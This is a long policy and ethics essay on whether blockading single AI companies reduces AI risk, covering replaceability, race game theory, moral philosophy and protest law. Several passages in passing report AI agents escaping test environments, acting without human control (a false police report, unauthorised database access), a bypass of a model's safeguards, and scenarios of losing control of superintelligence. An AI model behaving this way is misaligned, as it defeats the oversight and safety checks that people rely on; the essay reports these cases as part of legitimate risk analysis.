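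The charge that anyone can use the argument is harder to answer. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does contain a check. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks other developers create anyway, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with theirs. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report. However, Williams and Freund say the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic would write the comparison itself, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

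Someone deciding whether a blockade of Anthropic would hand the lead to a worse company would need independent measurements of how careful each developer is and some idea of which rival would benefit. Without both, they could conclude from the transfer objection that slowing the wrong company could raise the risk, but they couldn't tell which company that is.

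## The case that partial delay counts and replaceability is no excuse

Supporters of obstruction can reply to these objections that rivals would make up only part of what a blocked company lost, and that even a partial delay is worth having. They can also make the moral argument that a company doing something wrong can't excuse itself by saying that others would do it anyway. The two arguments need different evidence, and someone can accept the moral one while thinking that blockades achieve nothing.

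### What a short delay is worth

Katja Grace made the case for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), when many people who worried about AI would hardly discuss slowing it. She suspected that they treated any small quantity as zero, and so concluded that stalling AI was pointless if nobody could stall it forever. She objected that "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities".

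She also doubted that somebody always comes along to do valuable work. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, while about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. The comparison with AI in 2026 is weak, because several rich companies are looking for the same advances. Scarcity is a better reason to expect that rivals wouldn't fully replace an obstructed company's work now. Every frontier developer is short of chips, power and experienced researchers, and a rival that already uses all it has can't do much extra work at a few days' notice.

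Grace thinks people could do a lot with a delay. One year gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, so only a tiny part of it has to go to something useful. Safety research continues, relations between governments change, and the public can change its mind quickly, as it did about the pandemic in February 2020. She quotes Yudkowsky's guess that a retreat by both DeepMind and Anthropic would add perhaps a year. He meant this as a reason for despair, but Grace considers a year a large gain.

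They disagree about whether the extra time would change the outcome. In an example with invented numbers, a ten-day stoppage delays the field by 0.6 days, and there is a 10% chance that governments would agree to a halt in the year after superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If the agreement is equally likely on any day of that year, the chance that it falls within the extra 0.6 days is about one in 6,000. If superintelligence without a halt carries a 13% risk of catastrophe, the stoppage lowers that risk by about 0.002 percentage points. With eight billion lives at stake, that is still about 170,000 lives in expectation.

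So a supporter of blockades can fairly say that even a small delay counts. But an equally small harm would cancel the benefit. If the blocked company is safer than its rival by five percentage points, the benefit disappears once the blockade raises the rival's chance of being first by 0.04 percentage points at the blocked company's expense. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely. Partial delay is therefore a reason to reject the claim that a blockade does nothing, but it doesn't show whether a blockade does more good than harm.

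The value of a delay may also depend on when it comes. Grace acknowledged that safety research may be more productive when researchers have more advanced models to study, which would make a month gained later worth more than a month gained now. She didn't try to settle this. She was also unsure whether anyone should try to slow AI in the near term, though she tentatively guessed yes. Most of the methods she listed were milder than a blockade. They included persuading researchers and funders, criticizing AI work publicly, and limiting the supply of chips.

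### A race with one competitor fewer

Rivals might also slow down if one of the leaders dropped out. A simple game in Grace's essay shows when this would make sense. In her version of an ordinary arms race, a player spends 1 unit to build weapons, and whoever ends up with more weapons takes the other's 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

For AI, she adds a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds it. The average results for one player are then as follows.

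| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best move is now to copy the other. If protesters could force one player to stop, the other would do better to stop too, and the replacement rate would fall below zero, as it does in Gan's model when one lab nearly stops.

With these payoffs, copying the rival is best only if the chance of catastrophe is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, a player should build even if the rival has stopped. But Grace made up the payoffs, and she points out that human extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If each player loses 1,000 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, a player whose rival has stopped should stop too, even at a 1% chance of catastrophe. But if the rival is still building, the larger loss makes no difference. The player should keep building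 unless the chance is above 90%, because the danger is there whether or not it joins in.

That makes the game less encouraging for protesters than it first appears. The remaining player has to believe the other will stay out for good. And with five developers instead of two, stopping one still leaves each of the others facing rivals that build. A company may also give extinction less weight relative to its own profits than the public would like.

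### Whether the race depends on a few believers

In 2023 some people who feared AI made a bolder argument against replaceability. They thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic existed because their founders had unusual conviction. The founders had set out to build AGI when many researchers found the subject embarrassing and investors had little interest in it. Other companies were copying language models with no real plan to go further. If all three laboratories had closed, on this view, other companies would still have built AGI eventually, but perhaps decades later.

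Even in 2023, this was an argument for closing three companies at once, and it gave little support for blocking only one. By 2026, most of the argument no longer applied to the larger field, because a company no longer needed an unusual belief in AGI to see that advanced models sell.

The leaders' doubts don't seem enough to stop the race either. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race by themselves, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Grace had guessed, on what she admitted was little evidence, that convincing the ten most important lab leaders would produce a decent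 slowdown. That now looks optimistic unless the leaders can act together.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Some researchers are much better than their likely replacements, and losing them might set a company back by months. But the prediction of a delay of decades depended on the claim that only a few believers know which research direction to pursue, and that is no longer true of the field.

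### George and the more zealous chemist

Bernard Williams's story of George is a good introduction to the moral reply. George could take a weapons job that would otherwise go to a more zealous chemist. Williams made the job hard to refuse. George has just finished a doctorate and can't find other work, his health is poor, and his wife has had to take a job, which is hard on their small children. George opposes chemical and biological weapons. The older chemist who offers to get him the job isn't keen on them either, but says the laboratory will carry on without George.

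A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm that follow, should apparently tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this reasoning missed that people are responsible for what they do themselves in a way that they aren't for what others do. He offered no formula for weighing this against the consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture.

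The older chemist's advice is very close to Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals. In both, the reasoning is that dangerous research will happen anyway, so it is better for someone with scruples to do it. The argument is weaker for the company, though, because George would do good by working slowly, while a frontier developer that worked slowly would soon no longer be at the frontier. Whatever good the company does therefore has to come from better safeguards or from its influence on others.

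### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover examined the weapons scientist's excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He observed that the excuse would justify almost any job, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or as a torturer for the South African police. Yet he found it hard to refute because he thought acts should be judged by their consequences.

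Some versions of the excuse rest on bad arithmetic. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it. This answers a company that calls its own contribution too small to matter, but not one that says a rival would cause the same harm in its place.

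For that case Glover looked at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do useful research instead, make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover conceded that these effects may not be enough when the scientist is obscure, has a large family and can't find other work, which is roughly George's position. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI company's influence is closer to Russell's than to George's, so replaceability is less of an excuse for it, even if Karnofsky is right to doubt that a pause by Anthropic would have alarmed governments.

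The point about hypocrisy also applies to companies that warn about AI while building it. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats Hubinger's statement as a threat, though he presumably meant it as a warning.

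### Harm that several people cause together

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984), a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, replacement is complete, because two men shoot him at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, so each man can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway.

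Parfit later withdrew this claim, which many people would like to use against AI companies. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the two men together acted wrongly but that neither man's act was wrong, judged by its actual effects. He treated blame separately, and saw no injustice in punishing both men as severely as successful murderers if each meant to kill and knew nothing of the other. If they had agreed beforehand to shoot, each had acted wrongly in agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire.

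AI companies don't intend a catastrophe, and they haven't agreed to race. But the remark about the agreement still applies to them, because each company's progress gives its rivals a reason to hurry. A company that helps cause its rivals' haste can't excuse itself by treating that haste as beyond its influence.

Shelly Kagan thinks that ordinary reasoning about consequences can deal with many such cases. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011), he describes a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. The first 24 purchases change nothing, but the twenty-fifth leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, an average of one death per chicken bought. Kagan therefore doesn't need to divide the blame among customers, a method he rejects. If five people save 25 lives when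 four would have been enough, the fifth person hasn't saved five of them and should have helped somebody else.

With only a handful of frontier developers, each has a sizeable chance of being the one whose model causes a disaster. But Kagan's method compares what happens if the customer buys a chicken with what happens if she doesn't. If another shopper would have bought the same bird, her restraint saves no chickens. Kagan therefore answers the objection that one person's part is too small, but not the objection that someone else would do it instead.

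Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes even the chicken calculation, because a supply chain with enough slack can absorb a small change in demand and leave the expected effect of one purchase close to zero. Rivals with spare chips would provide similar slack in AI.

Julia Nefsky had already objected in 2011 that some collective harms have no triggering act. Kagan's article describes a torture machine with 1,000 switches. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but together they cause terrible pain. Kagan thinks some switch must change how the victim feels. Nefsky replies that there may be no such switch, just as no single grain turns a scattering of sand into a heap. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's view on the grounds that such harms must consist of either many tiny differences or a few large ones.

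This dispute matters more for protesters than for companies, whose contributions are perceptible. Nefsky has since argued that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to it. A protester could likewise say that one blockade among many helps to stop AI, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

### Blaming a company and blocking its door

These philosophers mostly ask whether someone may take part in a harm. Someone who chains OpenAI's door is instead burdening other people to prevent a harm, and she needs some reason to expect that she will prevent it.

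George's case shows how much the two questions differ. Suppose he accepts the job, but a protester blocks the laboratory door until he quits. The zealous chemist then takes the post, and the weapons arrive sooner. George's integrity may have been a good reason for him to refuse the job, but it gave the protester no reason to keep him out.

She also can't easily appeal to her own integrity. Glover discusses a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn: the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Anyone can live by that principle without leaving the public sidewalk, by declining to work for an AI company. Glover was wary of it even for people who only refuse, since they may avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. He also warned against confusing judgement of a person with judgement of an act. Somebody can admire Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail and still think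 the blockade was a mistake.

A defender of blockades could answer that a company risking everyone's lives has lost the right to complain about being blocked. This is partly right. If the company is acting wrongly, its lost working hours count for less, and a protester needs a smaller benefit to justify them. The chain on a closed office in February 2025 disrupted OpenAI so little that even a slight benefit might have justified it. But a blockade also burdens people who have done nothing wrong, such as visitors and neighbours. If it lets a less careful company take the lead, it puts everyone at greater risk, and the blocked company's wrongdoing doesn't excuse that.

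Nefsky's idea that people can help without making a difference may give someone a reason to join a campaign that has a real chance of success. But it doesn't make success more likely, and a campaign that does more serious harm needs a better chance of success.

So a protester may be right that OpenAI deserves blame, but that doesn't by itself justify blocking it. The moral reply is more direct for an employee. Coxon could have a reason to leave Anthropic without showing that his departure would slow it down.

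### What the excuse commits a company to

A company can't claim credit for speeding up cures while arguing that it doesn't speed up the danger because others would replace it. If a company accounts for 30% of the field's progress, and others would make up 80% of its contribution if it stopped, then 100 days of its work moves the field forward by only six days more than if it had stood idle. If that makes stopping the company nearly pointless, its work is also nearly pointless as a way of bringing new medicines sooner.

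The company's remaining defense is that it is safer than whoever would take its place, but this doesn't show that it should race. In one of Grace's examples, uncontrolled AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, a rival puts everything into speed, and the rival gets half the benefit of any safety work the first player does. Moving entirely to safety cuts the first player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but it is still the best choice because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance to win without much safety. Grace calls the model flawed, and other numbers can reverse the result. A company that relies on this defense would need to explain why it can't do as much good through safety research that its rivals can use.

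The company might reply that it was hard to replace when it started and is easy to replace now. Those claims are consistent, and both may well be true of OpenAI, whose success drew others into the field. But this is an odd defence, because the company would be saying that it helped create the rivals that now make it pointless to stop.

Protesters have to be consistent as well. Anyone who obstructs a company because it speeds up AI assumes that rivals wouldn't fully make up for its absence, and should accept that the company also brings some of AI's benefits sooner. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that other companies would soon catch up can still blame the company for taking part, but needs another reason to obstruct it.

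## The case that protest aims at rules for the whole industry

One such reason is that people who chain OpenAI's door in San Francisco are pressing for rules that would bind every frontier developer at once, not trying to reduce OpenAI's output. If so, it hardly matters how quickly rivals could do OpenAI's work.

### What the protesters ask for

In its written proposal, Stop AI calls on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy the existing ones and ban new ones permanently. Governments would start with models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, roughly what GPT-4 needed, and later lower the limit to 10^12, which a modern phone can do in about a second. They would also track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. In a separate press release, Stop AI lists OpenAI among the projects that would have to close.

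Stop AI hopes to achieve this by mobilising 3.5% of the population. It cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that peaceful campaigns of that size had a very high rate of success in toppling governments. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people, but the demonstration on the day of Anthropic's flotation drew a little over a hundred. Changing a policy is also a different task from toppling a government, and Stop AI says it uses the figure only to show what peaceful protest can do.

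Stop AI's other model is Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and company entrances. Stop AI says the group ended new oil and gas licences in the UK with the support of far less than 1% of the population. But Labour had campaigned on that policy before it won the 2024 election, so it is hard to know how much the blockades contributed.

The proposal also repeats the claim that a small group could easily stop AGI by barricading offices and data centres. Anyone who relies on that claim is trying to reduce output directly and still has to answer the replaceability objection.

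PauseAI, a separate organisation from PauseAI US, is more consistent. It wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty, and "never a unilateral pause", according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They accept that a pause alone is not a long-term solution. They also say that one way their movement could fail is if people got the impression that the West would pause while China won.

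The hunger strikers of 2025 asked for different things. Outside Google DeepMind, Michaël Trazzi asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduced the statement in full. In a Business Insider essay the same month, *I'm on hunger strike* (2025), Trazzi wrote that his protest "isn't about one lab unilaterally halting progress". In the essay, however, he asked Hassabis only to promise not to release another frontier model if the others agreed. A company could keep that promise and still build more powerful models for its own use, which is where recursive self-improvement would take place.

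Guido Reichstadter, who protested outside Anthropic, wanted the company to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did. The race dynamics and replaceability objections both apply to that demand. But he also wanted Anthropic to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), and neither objection applies to that.

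Trazzi's demand has since become standard at marches. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported that dozens of people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI in March 2026 to ask for a conditional pause. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at another march on 11 July, and the organisers had added China to the list of those who would have to stop.

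He also announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. This plan is weaker because a city rule could cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google DeepMind's London offices. The objections about race dynamics and replaceability would therefore apply to a pause in one city, just as they do to obstructing one company.

### How a protest at one company could reach the others

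The most obvious way protest could lead to rules for the whole industry is through politicians. Da Rui and Fournes write that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They think expert briefings often fail because politicians believe the experts but hear nothing about AI from voters, and so have little to gain by opposing a growing industry. A protest can show these politicians that some voters care about AI.

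It can do so only if she hears about it. On the morning Wynd Kaufmyn was due in court, she and about 20 other members of Stop AI held a press conference at City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to their press release. When Reichstadter began his fast, a commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* predicted that it would mostly reach people who already agreed with him. Kaufmyn's jail sentence, however, led to a national broadcast.

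A protest at one company can also work through its employees. A commenter on a second copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* argued that a hunger strike would start more arguments at Anthropic than elsewhere because many of its staff care about safety. The commenter added that Amodei had spoken publicly about the risks and would look inconsistent if the company treated the striker badly, but conceded that protesting outside the most reckless company would seem to make more sense.

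The careful company may therefore be the best one to persuade, even though, as the transfer objection holds, it is the worst one to slow down. Someone who chooses Anthropic for that reason should want protest that reaches its staff without delaying their work, so a blockade is a poor fit.

There is some evidence that staff would listen. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that competition kept any single company from slowing down alone. But Axios attributed the momentum mainly to leaps in capability and to disclosures such as OpenAI's about the attack on Hugging Face, so the petition is weak evidence that protests persuaded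 anyone.

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes going further, with a coordinated work stoppage. Researchers would make conditional pledges to stop work that advances AI capabilities, and a website would publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the companies. Those who stopped could take leave or keep coming to work but only work on safety. Unlike a blockade, this would allow safety research to continue.

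Company leaders can make conditional commitments too. Hassabis could promise to stop if everyone else did, and keep working until then. No rival would gain from the promise, so neither objection would apply. But because he could keep working, the promise would require very little of him. It might also never take effect, because one refusal would release every company that had made it.

According to Stop The AI Race (2026), the group behind the marches, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Amodei said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. Trazzi replies that a chief executive who expects to pause hasn't committed to pausing. Anthropic's June essay has the same weakness because Favaro and Clark wrote only what they expected the company to do.

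Such promises may also be legally risky. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to want a government's permission before making such promises, so private agreements may depend on government action.

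### Targets that every developer shares

Some campaigners focus on the whole industry rather than a single company. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that computer chips were a key place to intervene, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said the AI race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody in the world could get huge numbers of chips and the energy for new data centres.

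If governments reduced the total supply of chips, competitors could not buy the ones a ruined company would have ordered, as they do in one of Yudkowsky's examples. The limit would have to cover every country, or the chips and the work would go wherever it didn't apply. It would also leave existing data centres running, so whichever company already had the most chips would probably keep its lead.

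Krueger also spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, where he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action. He evidently thinks that blockades and chip limits belong to the same campaign. But a government can restrict chips without anyone blocking an office, so people who support both still need to explain how blockades would help bring about the limits.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

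Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law that lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. It lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including a false report to Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It also cites the companies' own statements as evidence against them. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

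If the plaintiffs won everything they asked for, none of the five companies could take over another's work or its lead, but Chinese developers and any American company outside the suit could. How much that would matter depends on how far behind those developers are and whether they would keep advancing without the five to learn from.

### Why the shape of the race matters

Whether promises are enough or enforceable rules are needed depends on what each developer gains by racing. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. An assurance game is similar, except that each side would rather stop if it were confident the other would too. The table gives one player's payoffs, using invented numbers.

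| What the two players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| You race, the other stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You stop, the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other player stops, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player races. So both players race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

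In the assurance game, the best choice depends on p, the probability that the other player stops. Stopping gives you 4p on average, and racing gives you 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so stopping is better when p is above two-thirds. A protest that raised each side's confidence in the other from 60% to 70% would therefore make stopping the better choice for both, even if the protest itself had slowed nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma, more confidence wouldn't change the best choice, because racing is better for each player whatever the other does.

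The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that they will all stop. Suppose it has four, each 90% likely to stop independently of the others, and a single one racing would spoil the pause. The chance that all four stop is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the threshold.

If a law imposed a penalty of more than 2 on anyone who raced, stopping would be the better choice in both games, whatever the other player did. Protesters therefore have a good reason to address governments, since they can do so without knowing which game the companies are playing.

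However, governments might also race each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival might attack a state before it finished building superintelligence. The state could also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, or the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over their own country. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

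In Katzke and Futerman's example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and restraint alone, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections wouldn't have to be perfect, and they think large data centres would be easy to spot.

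They are less hopeful about promises. A conditional commitment works if breaking it would be worse for a state than keeping it, and they doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to survival. They also give an example of a country building superintelligence out of fear of a rival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will choose to build.

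Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that either game is possible. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with losing the race, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when they are almost level. At intermediate levels of concern, either each state will pause only if it trusts the other, or the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which is a two-player version of the transfer objection. The paper concludes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited but is growing as people take the danger more seriously.

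In that model, the outcome depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Protesters could conceivably change that belief, which may be the best theoretical case for trying to get attention. But the model also gives a reason not to slow the side that is ahead, because a smaller lead brings the two sides closer to the conditions in which both race.

Katzke and Futerman write about states, so their argument doesn't show that companies would stop if they trusted each other. A company that cares more about its profits than about a shared danger could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if its government is not. In that case, a law could restrain companies at home, and a treaty with inspections could reassure governments about each other. Stop AI and PauseAI both want something like this.

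### How much better the rules would have to be

Better rules could offset the risk added by shifting the lead to a less careful company. In the earlier example, slowing the more careful company, A, shifted five percentage points of the chance of being first from A to B, which raised the total risk from 13% to 13.25%. If the same protest led to rules that cut every company's risk by about 1.9% of its current level (0.25 ÷ 13.25), the total would return to 13%. A's risk would fall from 10% to about 9.8% and B's from 15% to about 14.7%.

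That is a small requirement if the rules are certain to follow, but protesters can only change the odds. If a law would cut every company's risk by 20%, the blockade would have to make that law about nine percentage points more likely to avoid raising risk overall. Very few protests can have raised a national law's chances by that much. If protesters closed A permanently, so that the total risk rose to 15%, the rules would have to cut every company's risk by about 13% to offset the increase.

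No blockade so far has shifted close to five percentage points, so the real break-even figure for those blockades is probably close to zero. Their effect on risk then depends almost entirely on whether they make good rules more or less likely. If a blockade annoyed enough people to make the same law one percentage point less likely, it would raise total risk by about 0.026 percentage points without slowing anyone.

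### Why block the door?

This reply helps explain otherwise odd actions such as chaining the door of a closed office, which makes little sense as a way to delay research but some sense as a way to be noticed. But the same reasoning would justify a march just as well. Someone who defends obstruction in this way has to show that hindering people changes rules when a lawful demonstration would not.

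There is little evidence that obstruction helps win rules for the whole industry. Nobody has shown that the protest at Google DeepMind influenced what Hassabis said at Davos, and that protest was a fast that blocked nothing. The staff petition and the suit against five companies were also lawful. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Stop AI argues on its website that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly when enough people cooperate. That argument supports large, peaceful protests, but blocking doors may put off some of the people the group needs.

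One advantage of obstruction is that accepting arrest and jail shows more commitment than holding a sign for an hour. Da Rui and Fournes see some use for radical activists, who can widen the range of ideas the public will consider. They draw on the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements needed rebels as well as ordinary citizens, organisers and reformers inside institutions. But they don't want PauseAI to be the rebels. They use protests to show how many people care, and they warn that violent or illegal factions could destroy the group's legitimacy by attaching themselves to it.

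A defender of blockades might argue that disruption itself can lead to industry rules, because a company that keeps losing working days will start asking the government for them. But the losses would have to be large enough for the company to care, and losses that large could let its rivals gain customers, staff or the lead. This argument therefore brings back the objections that the appeal to industry rules was supposed to avoid.

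### The necessity defence

A protester who pleads necessity in court has a further problem, because blocking a door in the hope of a future treaty prevents very little harm.

In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break laws they don't object to in order to oppose a policy elsewhere. Gregory Schoon and others had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood around and disrupted its work to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. The court reasoned that disrupting a tax office would not stop the harm in El Salvador unless Congress then chose to act. And because Congress can always change its mind, the protesters had a lawful alternative, even if it had little hope of success.

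Kaufmyn blocked the company whose conduct she opposed, which is more direct than blocking a tax office over a foreign war, as the *Schoon* defendants did. She was also on trial in a California court under state law, where *Schoon* is not binding.

California's standard jury instruction on the necessity defense requires the defendant to prove that each element is more likely true than not. She must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil, had no adequate legal alternative, and created no greater danger than the one she avoided. She must have believed that her act was necessary to prevent the harm, as a reasonable person also would have. She must not have substantially contributed to the emergency.

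Protesters who say they are aiming at rules for the whole industry will find this test harder to pass. Their act can prevent the harm only if lawmakers respond, and marches, petitions and lawsuits with the same aim look like legal alternatives. If they say instead that they were stopping OpenAI, the prosecution can answer that other companies would have carried on. A prosecutor could even use the transfer objection to argue that the blockade created a greater danger, although that would be hard to argue about a closed office.

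It is unclear whether the judge let Kaufmyn's jury consider the necessity defence. Gazetteer SF reported that the court had quashed her lawyer's subpoena for Sam Altman, and that Kaufmyn expected a trial of about ten days if the judge allowed the defence and a shorter one if not. The AI expert Stuart Russell testified, but that does not establish that jurors could acquit her on grounds of necessity. Since necessity would have been a complete defence, the guilty verdicts on all four counts mean that the jurors either were not allowed to consider it or rejected it.

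The organiser quoted in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* had seen part of the difficulty in 2024. He wanted to base the defence on harm OpenAI was already doing, such as generating disinformation and deepfakes, as well as on extinction risk. A court could more easily accept that the existing harm was imminent. But people can make deepfakes with OpenAI's models even when its office is blocked, so chaining the door would not have prevented that harm either.

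## What rivals did when one company was stopped or slowed

No blockade has stopped a frontier developer long enough to show how its rivals would react, but other events have interrupted developers' work. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, and later that year OpenAI twice halted part of its training after its own AI agents got out of their test environments. Staff, contracts and computing capacity have also moved, or nearly moved, between companies. These cases are imperfect evidence of the replacement rate, but they are better than a guess.

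### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which is so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic let only selected institutions use it. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

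The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people in the industry suspected a political motive because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

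*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced in full on his blog.

Customers lost access to two models for about 19 days. The order blocked the use of finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones, and the company released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June, according to *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that people worried about AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. The ban on foreign employees may have hindered some research that relied on Fable or Mythos,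 though Anthropic did not say in its statement how much.

### Which models gained

Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, seemed to gain more than any other rival. Three or four days after the order, it released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and reminded customers that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable". Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% in a day. Zhipu must have trained the model before it knew about the order, so the order could at most have affected when and how the company launched it.

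The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) calculated each company's weekly share of the tokens, or pieces of text, that developers sent to models through OpenRouter.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (week of the order) | 23–29 June | Change since the week of the order, in points |
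|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
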